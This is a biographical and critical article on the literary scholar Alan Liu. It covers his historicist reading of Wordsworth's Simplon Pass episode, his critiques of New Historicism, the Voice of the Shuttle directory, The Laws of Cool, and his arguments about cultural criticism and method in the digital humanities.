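# Alan Liu, scholar of Romantic literature and the digital humanities

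## Who is Alan Liu, and what did he argue about Wordsworth?

Alan Liu is an American literary scholar and Distinguished Professor Emeritus of English at the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB). He first became known for his criticism of William Wordsworth, in which he looked for politics in poems that seem apolitical. Wordsworth belonged to Romanticism, the movement in British literature and art of about 1780 to 1850. Since 1994 Liu has worked mainly in the digital humanities, which use computing to study literature, history and culture, and also study computing itself as a humanist would. In UCSB's *Faculty Research Lecturer Alan Liu ponders ‘good’ knowledge* (2026), David Valentine, a UCSB earth scientist, called him "a leader in the field of digital humanities for over 30 years".

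### Career

Liu earned a BA at Yale in 1975, then an MA in creative writing (1979) and a PhD in English (1980) at Stanford. His dissertation was on the metaphors for speech in *The Prelude*, Wordsworth's long poem about the growth of his own mind. Yale had already hired him as an assistant professor in 1979.

Liu moved from Yale to UCSB in the late 1980s, though his own records differ by a year. His curriculum vitae, revised in March (Liu, 2026), has him at Yale until 1987 and at UCSB from 1988, while *Profile*, on his website (Liu, 2026), gives the dates as 1986 and 1987. He became a full professor in 1995 and Distinguished Professor in 2013, and, according to UC Santa Barbara, chaired the English department from 2008 to 2012. He retired in 2025. His CV still has his old title, but the university and his website list him as emeritus.

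Liu has received fellowships from the Guggenheim Foundation, the National Endowment for the Humanities and the American Council of Learned Societies. His colleagues at UCSB chose him as Faculty Research Lecturer for 2024–25, the highest honour they can give a fellow faculty member, and the university scheduled his lecture, on AI, for February 2026.

Liu has written four scholarly books, *Wordsworth: The Sense of History* (1989), *The Laws of Cool* (2004), which is about office work and information technology, *Local Transcendence* (2008) and *Friending the Past* (2018). Outside print, he is best known for Voice of the Shuttle, a web directory for the humanities that he started in 1994, and 4Humanities, an advocacy group he founded in 2010.

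### Napoleon in the Simplon Pass

Liu began publishing on Wordsworth in the early 1980s, as New Historicism was taking shape around the Shakespeare scholar Stephen Greenblatt. New Historicism is a school of criticism, prominent from the 1980s, that reads literary texts together with the politics and other documents of their time. As The New Republic's *The New Historicism* described it, Greenblatt looked in the margins of a text for traces of its relations with the institutions around it. This method suits Renaissance drama because kings attended the plays. It is harder to apply to Wordsworth, who lived through the French Revolution and the wars that followed but whose best-known poems are about lakes, mountains and his own mind. *Wordsworth: The Sense of History* is a 726-page account of why the Revolution and the wars are missing from those poems.

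Liu starts from a famous gap in Book 6 of *The Prelude*. In August 1790 Wordsworth, aged twenty, was walking through the Alps with a college friend, and they meant to cross by the Simplon Pass. They lost the path and went on climbing. When a peasant told them that their road now ran downhill, they realized that they had already crossed the Alps, the great moment of their tour, without noticing. Wordsworth, writing in 1804, breaks off the story here without saying how he felt in 1790, and addresses his own imagination, which has risen up in front of him "like an unfathered vapour" and left him "lost as in a cloud". Then he recovers and salutes its glory and its "strength of usurpation".

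Before Liu, the leading critic of these lines was Geoffrey Hartman, who read Wordsworth's career as a struggle between the mind and nature in which the poet discovers that his imagination can do without the natural world. Liu keeps this struggle but adds history as a third element.

Liu's argument depends on what happened in the fourteen years between Wordsworth's walk across the Alps and his writing about it. In May 1800 Napoleon led the main body of his army over the Great St Bernard Pass into Italy and sent a smaller force to the Simplon as a diversion. By 1804 Britain was at war with him again and afraid of invasion, and that year he made himself emperor. When Wordsworth wrote in 1804 about crossing the Alps at the Simplon, he did not mention Napoleon, whose own crossing was well known. But he did use "usurpation", a word for seizing a throne that belongs to somebody else, and Liu reads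 it as a trace of Napoleon in the poem.

Liu takes the diversion at the Simplon as a model for the whole episode. In *Wordsworth: The History in "Imagination"* (1984), the essay that became the book's first chapter, he calls nature "an imaginary antagonist against which the self battles in feint". Liu argues that while the poet wrestles with mountains, neither he nor his reader is looking at the serious opponent, history. He adds that a tourist like Wordsworth is a historical man who sees some scenery and at once thinks himself primitive and original. On his account, the later books of *The Prelude* on revolutionary France, near the poem's climax, have more force because the Simplon episode had kept their subject out of sight.

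This is what Liu means by saying that the poetry denies history, not that Wordsworth lied or forgot. In the publisher's description of Liu (1989), the denial is so strong and precise that critics must study it "as positive fact", and Liu finds it in the poetry's form. Over the years Wordsworth moved from descriptive verse to narrative and then to lyric, and Liu treats each move as a way of getting away from contemporary events. By the end, the growth of one man's mind stands in for the history of a nation. In the conclusion of *Wordsworth: The Sense of History*, Liu (1989) describes history as loss and dispossession that people undergo together, and imagination as the private gain that Wordsworth made out of it. He adapts William Blake's joke that Milton was of the devil's party without knowing it, saying that Wordsworth was of history's party without knowing it.

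This reading is hard to prove because most things are absent from most poems. The Simplon passage does not mention the price of corn, for example, but that does not suggest Wordsworth was denying it. An absence starts to be evidence when there was good reason to expect the subject to appear, and when something on the page is hard to explain without it.

There was good reason to expect Napoleon. Wordsworth had written a sonnet about him in 1802, and Book 10 of the 1805 *Prelude* has a scornful passage on the pope who came to crown him. The dating also fits the reading. If the lines on imagination had been found in a manuscript from the mid-1790s, they would have predated Napoleon's crossing and could not have been denying it.

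It is much less clear that the passage is hard to explain without Napoleon. Liu's reading gets some support a few lines later, where the mind stands beneath "banners militant" and thinks nothing of "spoils or trophies". But Wordsworth had used the same verb, "usurp", earlier in Book 6 without mentioning an emperor, when the sight of Mont Blanc "usurped upon a living thought" he had formed of it. An account published by the Swiss Academy of Humanities and Social Sciences (SAGW) explains the passage entirely through this kind of disappointment. It argues that Wordsworth's expectations kept exceeding what he saw, first at Lake Geneva, then at Mont Blanc, then four days later at the Simplon, and that he made a theory of the imagination out of these disappointments. This explanation needs nothing from outside the poem. Liu could reply that disappointment does not explain why Wordsworth describes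 the recovery in the language of conquest, and this seems fair. But then Napoleon explains only some of Wordsworth's word choices, which is a much weaker claim than that he is the hidden subject of the episode.

Liu bases his larger claim about form on more than one word, pursuing it through early landscape poems, the tragedy *The Borderers*, and *The Ruined Cottage*, a tale of rural poverty. A pattern across many poems is better evidence than a single gap. But if a poem that mentions the Revolution shows the presence of history, and a poem that omits it shows the denial of history, no poem can count against the theory.

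Liu was worried about something close to this. In the conclusion he warns of an "adversarial dogmatism" in New Historicist methods, "including my own", because a critic who always looks for the gap between a work and its time ends up finding the same gap everywhere and answering it with the same irony. He proposes instead to give the past the benefit of the doubt and look for signs that the poet already half knew what he was leaving out. He therefore ends the book with "Composed upon Westminster Bridge" and the other poems connected with Wordsworth's trip to Calais in 1802, and looks ahead to the late sequences about tours and monuments, in which he thinks Wordsworth gave up some of his imagination to get public history back. This makes the theory easier to test, because a critic can check whether a poet later returned to what he had left out, and a return is some evidence that he had left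 it out.

Hartman had a chance to answer in person in August 1990, when Liu introduced a panel on the book at the Wordsworth Summer Conference in Grasmere and Hartman was one of the discussants.

### "There is no nature"

The book is known partly for a dispute over one sentence, in which Liu writes that "there is no nature except as it is constituted" by political definitions that particular forms of government make possible. He adds that whenever a nation is in crisis, it has to revise its landscape, "the image of its own nature".

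Lower Rydal Falls, in the Lake District, illustrates his argument. It was a celebrated view, and Wordsworth put it into his early poem *An Evening Walk*. The falls stood on the estate of Sir Michael Le Fleming, who was hard on trespassers, including Wordsworth and Coleridge. Visitors needed permission to see them, and looked from a summer house whose window framed the water like a picture. Liu (1989), in *The Power of Formalism*, sums up this taste for picturesque views as "the enclosure act of the eye", after the laws that turned common land into private property. The waterfall was real, but the "nature" that tourists came to admire was a composed view, and law and ownership did much to shape it.

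The English critic Jonathan Bate rejected this view. In *Romantic Ecology*, Bate (1991) set out to recover Wordsworth as a poet of the natural world whose politics were fundamentally green. The book helped to found ecocriticism, the study of literature in relation to the environment. Bate quoted Liu as claiming that "There is no nature", and called this a profoundly unhelpful thing to say when people most urgently needed to deal with the damage that human consumption was doing to the earth.

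Davies (2018), in *Romantic ecocriticism*, a survey of the field, compares the two passages and says that Bate's quotation, which omits everything after "except", might fairly be called misleading, though he admires its nerve. In Bate's defence, Liu did write "There is no nature" elsewhere in the book, but he explained there that believing nature exists in the way a tree exists mistakes an abstraction for a thing, and that people use this abstraction to make human arrangements look rightful. This argument doesn't cast doubt on the existence of trees, and someone who accepts it can still want to stop people cutting them down. Timothy Morton, himself an environmentalist, later argued in *Ecology without Nature* (2007) that the idea of "nature" gets in the way of a proper relationship with the earth and its living things, a position closer to Liu's than to Bate's.

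Bate had a better argument than the quotation he used. According to Davies, the early ecocritics complained that New Historicists saw nothing in nature writing except disguised conflicts between people, and so missed the question of how people ought to live with the rest of the world. That complaint does apply to the Simplon chapter, because if the mountains are a feint, a reader has little reason to keep paying attention to them.

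John Barrell, a critic on the historians' side, replied in a review of *Romantic Ecology* that its green politics showed no interest in economics, and that Bate read poems as if language were a clear pane of glass. Bate answered, following John Ruskin, that the material basis of political economy is not money or labour but "pure air, water and earth". Davies says that few scholars of Romanticism outside ecocriticism have accepted the attack on New Historicism. Liu seems to have thought the subject worth discussing. According to his CV, he organised a session on "Green Romanticism" for the Modern Language Association's convention in 1992, the year after Bate's book came out.

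### "What is the connection?"

By then Liu had published a more damaging criticism of New Historicism than Bate's, and it applied to his own work. "The Power of Formalism" appeared in 1989, the same year as his Wordsworth book, but Liu had been making its argument for several years. According to his own list of talks, he gave a version at the University of Wisconsin in February 1986 and another that December, titled "The Value of New Historicism: A Self-Critique".

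Liu opens the essay with several striking scenes, imitating the New Historicists he criticises, who liked to begin this way. In 1635, Charles I watches a court entertainment from a seat facing the stage, exactly in line with the painted perspective. In the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's prison design, an inspector sees into every cell from a central tower. Liu adds his own waterfall, where the tourist's eye rules the landscape as Bentham's inspector rules the prisoners. All these scenes share a plot in which a single line of authority tries to keep many unruly particulars in order, though sometimes, as in studies of carnival, the particulars escape its control.

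Liu compares New Historicist criticism to an art history lecture with two slides side by side on the screen, where the lecturer always asks, "what is the connection?" Scholars in an older field, the history of ideas, could answer that question. To connect a pamphlet with a poem, a scholar such as Arthur Lovejoy named an idea found in both and traced how the poet had come by it. By the 1980s critics had, for good reasons, stopped believing that ideas travelled this way, but they had put nothing in place of that explanation. A New Historicist essay therefore sets a historical context beside a literary text with only "a connection of pure nothing" between them.

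Likeness fills the space. A king is like an author, and a prison is like a view. Liu says that, in his experience, critics of the school most often accuse it of dealing in metaphor, and he admits that he is "embarrassed" when he compares Wordsworth's eye for landscape with Bentham's inspector. The Simplon chapter is open to the same charge. It likens imagination to Napoleon because both usurp, and nature to the force at the Simplon because both are feints. The parallels are exact and rather beautiful, but they don't show how a military manoeuvre of 1800 got into a poem of 1804, or whether it did.

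That is why the title mentions formalism, the kind of criticism that attends to a work's internal patterns, such as ironies, paradoxes and ambiguities, and leaves its historical surroundings to others. Myers says in *The New Historicism in Literary Study* that disdain for formalism unified the New Historicists. Liu thinks they never left it. They took the habits that an earlier generation had used on short poems and applied them to the whole of society, as though society were a poem too. As a result, they could not settle whether carnivals and satires threatened the authorities or helped them by giving discontent a harmless outlet. Close reading can show that a text is ambiguous about power, but finding out how the text affected people takes a different sort of inquiry.

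Liu also offers an unflattering explanation for why clever people put up with this. He argues that professors of literature felt powerless, so they wrote about subversion in the Renaissance, where it carried no risk for them. Hanging and quartering, he remarks, are less palpable to a modern scholar than the loss of tenure. He has some testimony to support this claim about motives, which could otherwise easily be unfair. Louis Montrose, a leading New Historicist, had written that "a nagging sense of professional, institutional, and political impotence" lay behind the movement's interest in writing as action.

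Liu says that he remains committed to New Historicism, and ends with a programme for mending it. Critics should first study the history of their own method, back through the protest movements of the 1960s to the nineteenth-century historians who also called their work new. From that history they could build a theory that admits what the method owes to formalism. The theory should lead to a revived study of rhetoric, which would treat a text as something that people in a particular situation do to other people. These are sensible proposals for future work, but they don't include a way to tell a real link between a poem and an event from a chance resemblance.

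A year later Liu (1990), in *Local Transcendence*, extended his criticism to cultural anthropology, the new cultural history and much recent French theory. All of these, he thought, drew their authority from detail. He compares the scene in *The Prelude* where the boy steals a boat with *Neuromancer*, William Gibson's 1984 science fiction novel. Wordsworth mentions the same willow tree three times. Gibson's hero, asleep in a capsule hotel, claws at a slab of temperfoam. Neither detail matters much to the plot. Liu suggests that such dull particulars make an invented world convincing, and that scholarship works in the same way, by piling up odd facts about a period until the reader feels that he has been there. He calls the resulting attitude "detached immanence", in which the critic seems to be deep inside another world while remaining safely outside it. Scholars now wrap themselves in context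 as they once did in universal truths. But "context", he writes, "is not the same as 'culture'", because it is a grid that the critic lays over people's lives in order to have something to read.

The essay gave its title to the 2008 collection, and by then Liu had been building websites and databases for more than a decade. In *Local Transcendence: Essays on Postmodern Historicism and the Database*, Liu (2008) asks how the New Historicist's anecdote relates to a field in a database, which is also a small piece of information taken out of its context and placed beside others. Callahan (2009), in *Liu's Ethics of the Database*, reads the book as a long reply to reviewers of *The Laws of Cool* who had pressed Liu on what he meant by history. James Chandler, a scholar of Romanticism at the University of Chicago, observed on the book's jacket that Liu was still asking "what's the connection?"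 and now applied the question to hyperlinks as well.

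## How did a Wordsworth scholar come to study information technology?

Liu began collecting hyperlinks for other scholars in 1994. He was writing a book, *The Future Literary*, on the relation between being well read and being well informed, and had been studying the internet for it. On his website, Liu describes his turn to information technology as a way to "close the circuit" between the historical and technological imaginations. In *Globalizing the Humanities* (1998), he also attributes it to being lonely online. His colleagues had barely discovered email, and he felt like the self-aware computer at the end of *Neuromancer*.

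### Voice of the Shuttle

His first remedy was a 124-page manual, *The Ultrabasic Guide to the Internet for Humanities Users at UCSB* (October 1994), which the campus bookstore sold for $11. In December, to give his colleagues a reason to go online, Liu began gathering online material they might want to read. He put it in Voice of the Shuttle, a directory of annotated links that only people on campus could see until it opened to the public on 21 March 1995. Liu found most of the links himself, spending about two hours a night with a slow modem and a text-only browser.

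The name of Liu's website, Voice of the Shuttle, comes from the myth of Philomela, who wove a tapestry to tell how her brother-in-law had raped and mutilated her. One engineer, misled by the word "shuttle", wrote to Liu that they "had to see what NASA had to say about the humanities".

By 1998 the directory had grown to some 70 pages covering 23 to 30 disciplines, depending on how one counted, and 800 to 1,000 different computers connected to it on a weekday in term. Liu sorted the links by discipline and then usually by historical period, so the English literature page went from the Middle Ages through the Renaissance and the eighteenth century to the Romantics. This copied the way universities divide up research, but he made exceptions. Topics that several disciplines studied, such as censorship, got their own sections, and "Cyberculture" got a page because scholars were then inventing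 the field. The main menu also put literature next to art, two fields he thought universities connected badly. At Yale he had noticed how few people in the English department ever crossed the street to the art museum, and he wrote that "the Web at least removes the street".

Choosing links also meant judging which texts deserved readers. In September 1995 the Unabomber, who had been attacking academics and others with bombs since 1978, forced newspapers to publish his manifesto by threatening to kill again. Time Warner soon put the text online. Three weeks later, in *Should We Link to the Unabomber?* (1995), Liu asked whether a scholarly directory should link to it. The manifesto was clearly relevant to people who study technology and society, and it read like an academic paper, with endnotes. But its author had used violence to get it published, and some of his victims worked at universities.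 Liu argued that putting a copy on one's own server plainly helps to spread the text. He thought linking to somebody else's copy helps in a weaker and mainly symbolic way, but still raises an ethical problem. He called the affair a test of "the ethics of pure research".

Readers in 1995 depended on lists like his to find things online, so a link in one of them was a real recommendation. Liu soon saw how much attention a link could bring when CNN's website mentioned the essay and more than 3,000 people a day came to the directory.

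Liu told Logan (2017), in *A Pioneering Netizen*, that in those days "I thought I could edit the internet". He saw Yahoo as his competitor, since it too was then a list that people compiled by hand. In October 2001, after a year's work, Jeremy Douglass and Robert Adlington replaced the hand-coded pages with a database that visitors could add to. At some point a hacker emptied the site. Logan says the attack came before the rebuilding and prompted it, while *Voice of the Shuttle (VoS)*, Liu's own short history, places it a few years after the rebuilding. Liu's order is more likely, because he describes an SQL injection, which slips hostile commands into a database, and the hand-coded pages had no database.

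Douglass repaired the defences, but Liu was already adding fewer links as people turned to search engines, and work effectively stopped in about 2009. The subtitle of *Hacking the Voice of the Shuttle* (2016) calls this "the growth and death of a boundary object", a sociological term for something that several groups share but use in different ways. The directory fits that description well, since professors used it for research, schoolteachers suggested sites for it, and pupils with book reports due wrote to ask Liu who the characters in *Moby-Dick* were. Once search engines could serve each of these groups separately, they needed a common list less. Liu still thinks the categories are worth having, because only someone who knows a field can work out how its parts are related.

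### *The Laws of Cool*

By 1999 the directory had a page on business theory and another, called "Laws of Cool", that listed cool websites. Liu's next book, *The Laws of Cool* (2004), combines the two subjects.

Liu's book is about knowledge work, paid work that consists mainly of handling information, which he treats as the dominant form of work in the present economy. An earlier essay, *Knowledge in the Age of Knowledge Work* (1999), opens with a scene from David Lodge's novel *Nice Work* in which Robyn, a lecturer in English, visits a foundry and recoils from the noise and dirt. Robyn has to leave the university to find industry, but by the time Liu was writing, business had come to the university. He says in the book that he went to sleep a cultural critic and woke up "metamorphosed into a data processor".

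Companies that depend on knowledge work expect their employees to keep learning all their lives, work in teams and think of themselves as part of the firm. Liu gave the management bestsellers that promote these ideas the kind of attention he had given to Wordsworth. In *Interview with Alan Liu* (2006), he told the media theorist Geert Lovink that the search for the great American novel was over and business literature had won. He worries that the firm's culture absorbs the rest of a person's identity. Rules about which document format to use and rules about how to behave become "all one protocol", he says, and this replaces what people used to call culture.

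The book describes how information technology helped bring this about, in chapters on automating, "informating" and networking. Automating hands a person's task to a machine. Informating, a term Shoshana Zuboff coined in the 1980s, means that the machine also turns the task into data that people can study. Networking then connects the machines and the people who use them. Liu treats the 1980s as the turning point because office life, business thinking and computing all changed in that decade, as personal computers and networks took over from mainframes.

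Few people can afford to leave this system, and most of them don't rebel against it either. They are cool about it, an attitude Liu sums up as "I work here, but I am cool". His example is someone who looks at slightly kinky web pages at work as a way of being more than a member of the team. Cool websites similarly pile up graphics, slang and links until nothing useful gets through, so Liu defines cool as "information designed to resist information". He writes about Jodi, a pair of artists whose site in the mid-1990s showed visitors screens of what looked like broken code. Such a page is appealing because an employer can do nothing with it. It leaves room for something outside the company's knowledge, which Liu calls an "ethos of the unknown".

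Liu acknowledges that cool is a very small form of resistance, since cool people and their employers both want the newest thing. According to his publisher, he thinks cool is too often "narrow, shallow, and self-centered". He therefore wants to educate it, and in *The Laws of Cool* he imagines the humanities as the sensei in a "virtual dojo of cool".

Above all, the humanities could teach history. Managers justify constant change with what the economist Joseph Schumpeter called creative destruction, in which new products and firms keep wiping out old ones. Someone who knows only the present sees what this process creates, while a historian can also say what it destroyed and describe earlier lives in which work had a different place. In his first book, Liu had looked for history in poems that left it out, and he faced a similar problem with offices that replace their methods every few years.

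The arts could add what Liu calls "destructive creativity", a reversal of Schumpeter's "creative destruction". An artist builds destruction into a work so that the audience has to notice it, whereas nobody is expected to mourn the old files that new software routinely makes unreadable. Liu's chapter on the subject covers William Gibson, who published a poem about an old family photograph album on a diskette in 1992, as part of the art book *Agrippa (A Book of the Dead)*. The poem scrolled up the screen once and then encrypted itself so that its owner could not read it again.

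### Was he exaggerating?

*The Laws of Cool* received an honourable mention for a Modern Language Association book prize in 2005. Reviewers admired its range, though Christopher, in *The Laws of Cool by Alan Liu*, warned that reading it was "quite the lengthy process". The most important criticism came from N. Katherine Hayles, in *Attacking the Borg of Corporate Knowledge Work* (2005), and Johanna Drucker, in *Humanities Games and the Market in Digital Futures* (2005). According to a summary of *Understanding Knowledge Work*, Liu's reply to them, both admired the book but thought it exaggerated the influence of corporate knowledge work and offered too weak an answer to that work's disregard for history. Drucker put more hope in humanists building their own digital tools, designed around interpretation and point of view.

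In the reply, Liu recalls standing in line at a 1989 convention to shake hands with Cleanth Brooks, one of the New Critics, who had taught a generation of Americans to read poems closely. He heard strangers tell Brooks, "You changed my life." Many people had first responded to the New Critics' talk of paradox and irony with "huh?", and Brooks had won them over by teaching, most influentially through *Understanding Poetry* (1938), the textbook he wrote with Robert Penn Warren. Liu thinks cool is the "huh?" of the present, a shrug with some intelligence behind it that a good teacher could bring out. But he admits that critical books like his own can't do this by themselves, and he calls for "something like a new-media textbook/anthology for our times".

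This comes close to accepting the second objection but does little to answer the first. Liu says that the New Critics' case against industrial society may have looked exaggerated too. That is true, but a claim can change people's lives and still be exaggerated. Management bestsellers are good evidence of what consultants were selling, but not of how many workplaces changed as a result. Liu told Lovink that he could "only scratch the surface" of business because he lacked the numerical skills. He also praised engineers and system administrators who do their jobs without pretending to belong to the corporate culture. If they can stay outside it, that culture is less pervasive than the book suggests.

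Lovink doubted the value of destructive creativity, which he often saw as little more than "self-destruction or predictable critiques of mainstream media". Liu replied that pranks from the outside were not enough, and that he wanted to train "destruction managers", people inside institutions who could limit the harm innovation does. His proposal is more practical than a vanishing poem but also vaguer, since a company laying people off can also claim to be managing destruction.

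### Transcriptions, *Agrippa* and online reading

Liu's CV lists several projects similar in purpose to the textbook he called for, but no such textbook. Transcriptions (1998–2007) began with a federal teaching grant while he was still writing *The Laws of Cool*. It created courses that studied computing alongside the earlier "information ages" of speech, handwriting and print. From 2001, English majors at UCSB could specialise in the subject.

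The Agrippa Files, a website that Liu and his graduate students opened in 2005, lets anybody examine Gibson's vanishing poem and the book that contained it. The book is rare, and most people know the poem from unauthorised copies online. With help from the publisher, Kevin Begos, the team posted photographs of the book, the code that encrypted the poem, and letters and contracts from the project. The work's makers designed it to destroy itself, and readers need the code to understand the destruction. In 2008 the team worked with a digital forensics laboratory at the University of Maryland to test whether an original diskette was still readable. Liu was also lead author of a 2005 plan for preserving other electronic literature as the machines it ran on decayed.

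Transliteracies (2005–10) was much larger, with 24 faculty members from at least 11 disciplines and 7 University of California campuses. It studied how people read online. Lovink was surprised that anyone would choose such a passive activity. Liu answered that reading has never been passive, and pointed to medieval copyists who added their own glosses, the commonplace books in which early modern readers collected passages, and the reading societies of Wordsworth's time. He suspected there were "hidden intelligences" in skimming and searching as well, and he didn't want Google, Amazon and Adobe to be the only ones working on them. The project's website collected reports on reading tools and research. The working groups started with a broad survey, but Liu (2016) recounts that the project ended up concentrating on whether social networks could improve how scholars read.

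The result was RoSE, the Research-oriented Social Environment, which Liu directed from 2008 to 2013. RoSE treated the history of writing as a social network. Every author, living or dead, had a profile page, as did every work and user. The team filled RoSE with catalogue information from sources such as Project Gutenberg, the free library of older books, but it held no full texts. Users could add people, works and the relationships between them, see the results as a diagram, and arrange what they found on a "storyboard" to make an argument.

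Suppose a student used it to ask how lonely Wordsworth was when he wrote "I wandered lonely as a cloud". The student opens Wordsworth's page and adds his sister Dorothy, whose journal for April 1802 describes the two of them coming upon the daffodils. The student enters the journal as a source for the poem, which Wordsworth wrote about two years later, and then adds his wife, Mary, because he said she had supplied the two lines about "the bliss of solitude". The diagram now links three people to a poem about being alone. The student can use a storyboard to put the walk, the journal and the poem in order, and might add a last link to John Stuart Mill, who wrote that reading Wordsworth had helped him out of a depression in 1828.

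This partly answers Liu's question to the New Historicists about the connection between a text and its context. A user of RoSE has to name the link between two things, as friend, collaborator or influence, for example, and can't just set them side by side. Naming a link doesn't prove it, though, so the student would still have to find Dorothy's journal somewhere else and read it.

### *Friending the Past*

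*Friending the Past* (2018) gives the theory behind RoSE. Liu uses "sense of history" to mean, roughly, a community's shared awareness of belonging with people from other times, which he thinks has always depended on media. In a society without writing, a storyteller made the dead feel present to listeners. The great printed histories of the nineteenth century gave a common past to readers who would never meet. Networked media connect far more people, but mostly to others who are online at about the same time. Feeds that put the newest posts first, for example, leave little room for people who have stopped posting.

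In 2006 Liu told Geert Lovink that office life had a "hyper-compressed sense of 'now'", which he compared to a prison, or a cubicle. He also said he didn't believe in "Web 2.0", the fashionable name for the new blogs and social networks, because he didn't believe in "People 2.0". He thought the idea encouraged people to skip the longer social history that had produced the users of these sites.

His comparison favors the past because it sets the best historical writing of the nineteenth century against the everyday internet. Victorians also read newspapers, which were out of date by the next morning. And the web has made old books much easier to find, as RoSE's use of Project Gutenberg shows. The argument is more convincing as a claim about design. RoSE used the same profile pages and links as a commercial social network but gave the dead the same standing as the living, which shows that a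 network doesn't have to focus only on the present. However, RoSE only reached a test version, so we can't tell whether many people would want to use a network like it.

The book ends by comparing Romantic poetry with the interactive timelines that programmers build for websites. Liu knew both subjects. From 1995 he and Laura Mandell had edited Romantic Chronology, an online guide to the years 1780 to 1850. They turned it into a database, then turned it back into plain pages in 2013 because the old software had become hard to maintain. A timeline usually gives each event a single date, but Wordsworth's crossing of the Alps would need at least two, one for the walk and one for the poem.

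## What has Liu asked of the digital humanities?

In January 2011, on a panel at the Modern Language Association's convention in Los Angeles, Liu told an audience of digital humanists that they were ignoring the politics of their own work. He was criticising his own field, as he had done with New Historicism in the 1980s. He ran short of time and improvised a shortened version of his paper. He then posted the full text, *Where is Cultural Criticism in the Digital Humanities?* (2011), and expanded it into a chapter of the same title for a 2012 collection.

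### "Not even cool"

By cultural criticism Liu means the work humanists have done since the late 1960s on how class, race, gender, money and the state shape culture. Digital humanists argued about their tools, for example over whether a text really is a tidy hierarchy of chapters, paragraphs and sentences, which is how it is usually encoded for a computer. But they seldom asked how their work helped or hindered the companies and governments that profit from moving information around. "When the order comes down from the funding agencies", Liu writes, they press the "execute" button on whatever project will gather the most data and process it most efficiently. He writes that digital humanists "are not even cool", since the office workers in *The Laws of Cool* at least felt uneasy about this kind of work.

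This is an exaggeration, and Liu admits in a note that he is simplifying, since theorists of textual editing such as Jerome McGann had long treated it as a social matter.

Liu was worried mostly about timing. Literary scholars were then debating "distant reading", Franco Moretti's approach of studying thousands of books together, often by computer, instead of reading a few closely. Moretti had begun working with the digital humanist Matthew Jockers at Stanford, and after decades of working in isolation, digital humanists were being invited into the mainstream. Liu feared that they would be treated as servants, handling the data while others decided what it meant. He argued that Moretti's books had changed literary studies because Moretti placed his graphs within a theory of history and society. Digital humanists would therefore have to move from metadata, the labels that describe a text or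 file, to "the power, finance, and other governance protocols of the world".

Questions about database design can lead quickly to political ones. A database with a single field for an author's nationality has to list Joseph Conrad under one country, and anyone who thinks hard about that field will soon be thinking about empires and passports.

Liu wanted the field to remain useful. He says humanists worry both that they are mere instruments, teaching skills for other people's purposes, and that they are no use at all. He knew of parents who complained to the head of an English department at graduation that their daughter's degree was only good for a job at Starbucks. Because digital humanists work with instruments, he thought they could help broaden the idea of what an instrument is for. He advised them to talk to media artists, hackers, and scholars of science and technology studies, who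 examine how people, machines and institutions produce knowledge together.

Stephen Ramsay, speaking on the same panel in 2011, told the audience that people who don't make anything aren't digital humanists. In September 2013 he answered Liu in a blog post, "Why I'm In It", saying the chapter had made him wonder whether they were still friends. Ramsay took the criticism seriously but thought that cultural criticism left people "beached and blocked", more aware of the system but no better able to change it. He also thought Liu had assumed critique comes in only a few forms.

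Liu (2013) replied on the same day and largely agreed. He said humanists can affect individual students deeply, but after graduation these students become employees and consumers whose love of Jane Austen stays private. Critics write about classes and nations they have no means of reaching, which he compared to "shouting across a far chasm". But employers and governments need technical training, so they can't cut that link with the universities. Liu wanted digital humanists to use it to pass on more than skills.

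To do so, they would need what he called "mediating objects of inquiry", subjects that belong both to their own work and to politics. That summer people were arguing about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency, and one digital humanist had complained about his colleagues' silence. Liu suggested starting from words such as "analysis", "openness" and "private", which matter to both text-mining projects and spy agencies. Somebody had once asked him, about RoSE's profile pages for dead authors, whether the dead have a right to privacy. He found it a better question after a trip to Australia, where he learned of Aboriginal rules against naming or picturing the dead.

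Others questioned whether Liu was asking the right thing. According to dh+lib's summary of the exchange for librarians, the rhetorician Alex Reid wanted scholars to rethink what kinds of things exist and act, and to notice how far habits formed by print were holding them back, rather than respond to the critiques as such. Ted Underwood, in *On the novelty of "humanistic values"*, doubted the premise that computing in the humanities must respond to a crisis of the humanities. This is a good objection to Liu's talk of responsibility, because scholars who count words in novels have no obvious duty to defend other fields, such as philosophy. Liu could reply that defending the humanities is in their own interest, since most of them work in English departments.

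### From numbers to meaning

Liu next asked about method. In *The Meaning of the Digital Humanities* (2013), he examines in detail a study by Ryan Heuser and Long Le-Khac of the Stanford Literary Lab. They wrote a program called Correlator to find out how vocabulary changed across 2,958 British novels from 1785 to 1895. A user gave it a "seed word", and it looked for other words whose frequency rose and fell with the seed's from decade to decade. They called such a group a word cohort.

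They began with "integrity", "modesty", "sensibility" and "reason", which earlier scholarship on the novel had suggested. The program returned a large cohort of abstract words expressing judgement, which grew much rarer over the century. One part, labelled "social restraint", had 136 words, including "gentle", "vanity", "delicacy" and "reserve". Then, more or less by luck, they tried the word "hard". This produced another very large cohort, made up of action verbs, colours, numbers, parts of the body and physical adjectives, which had become much more common.

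Heuser and Le-Khac attributed the two trends to where novels were set. In a village people know one another and can judge each other's conduct, while in a city they live among strangers and rely on what they can see. The critic Raymond Williams had described this change in English society and fiction decades earlier.

Liu asks how Heuser and Le-Khac got from the word counts to the village and the city. Many digital humanists hope for what he calls "tabula rasa interpretation", in which the computer finds a pattern before anyone has a theory about it. He doubts this is possible, because someone with no concept to fit a list of words would see only a list. He has some evidence from the study. Correlator's raw cohorts contained words that didn't seem to belong and lacked others that did, so Heuser and Le-Khac tidied the cohorts and filled them out using categories from the *Historical Thesaurus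 of the Oxford English Dictionary*, which sorts English words by meaning and date.

Liu then looked into how the editors had made the thesaurus. From 1965, a team at the University of Glasgow spent decades copying words onto paper slips and sorting them by hand. Yet Christian Kay, one of the chief editors, wrote that the classification should "emerge" from the data. So the editors, whose judgement was supposed to complete the machine's work, had also hoped to keep their own preconceptions out of the classification. Liu also noticed that concrete words tended to enter English before abstract ones, the reverse of the order in the novels. He says this doesn't refute Heuser and Le-Khac, but that they would need to test how unusual the nineteenth century was.

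Liu draws his own account of such research from Andrew Pickering, who studied physicists searching for quarks. In this account, researchers keep adjusting their ideas and their machines to each other until both are stable for a while. Liu compares this to ice-skating, in which neither the dancer nor the skates could stand up alone.

It is a convincing description of how the work goes, but it doesn't tell a reader when to believe the result. Anybody with the same novels can check the word frequencies. The explanation is less secure, because the trends would look much the same if novelists had learned to show a scene without commenting on it, wherever they set it. George Eliot fits either explanation. She wrote late in the period about rural communities, and her novels use the older, abstract vocabulary, but she is also famous for commenting on her characters. Liu had earlier asked the New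 Historicists about this connection between a text and its time, and studying more texts has not answered his question.

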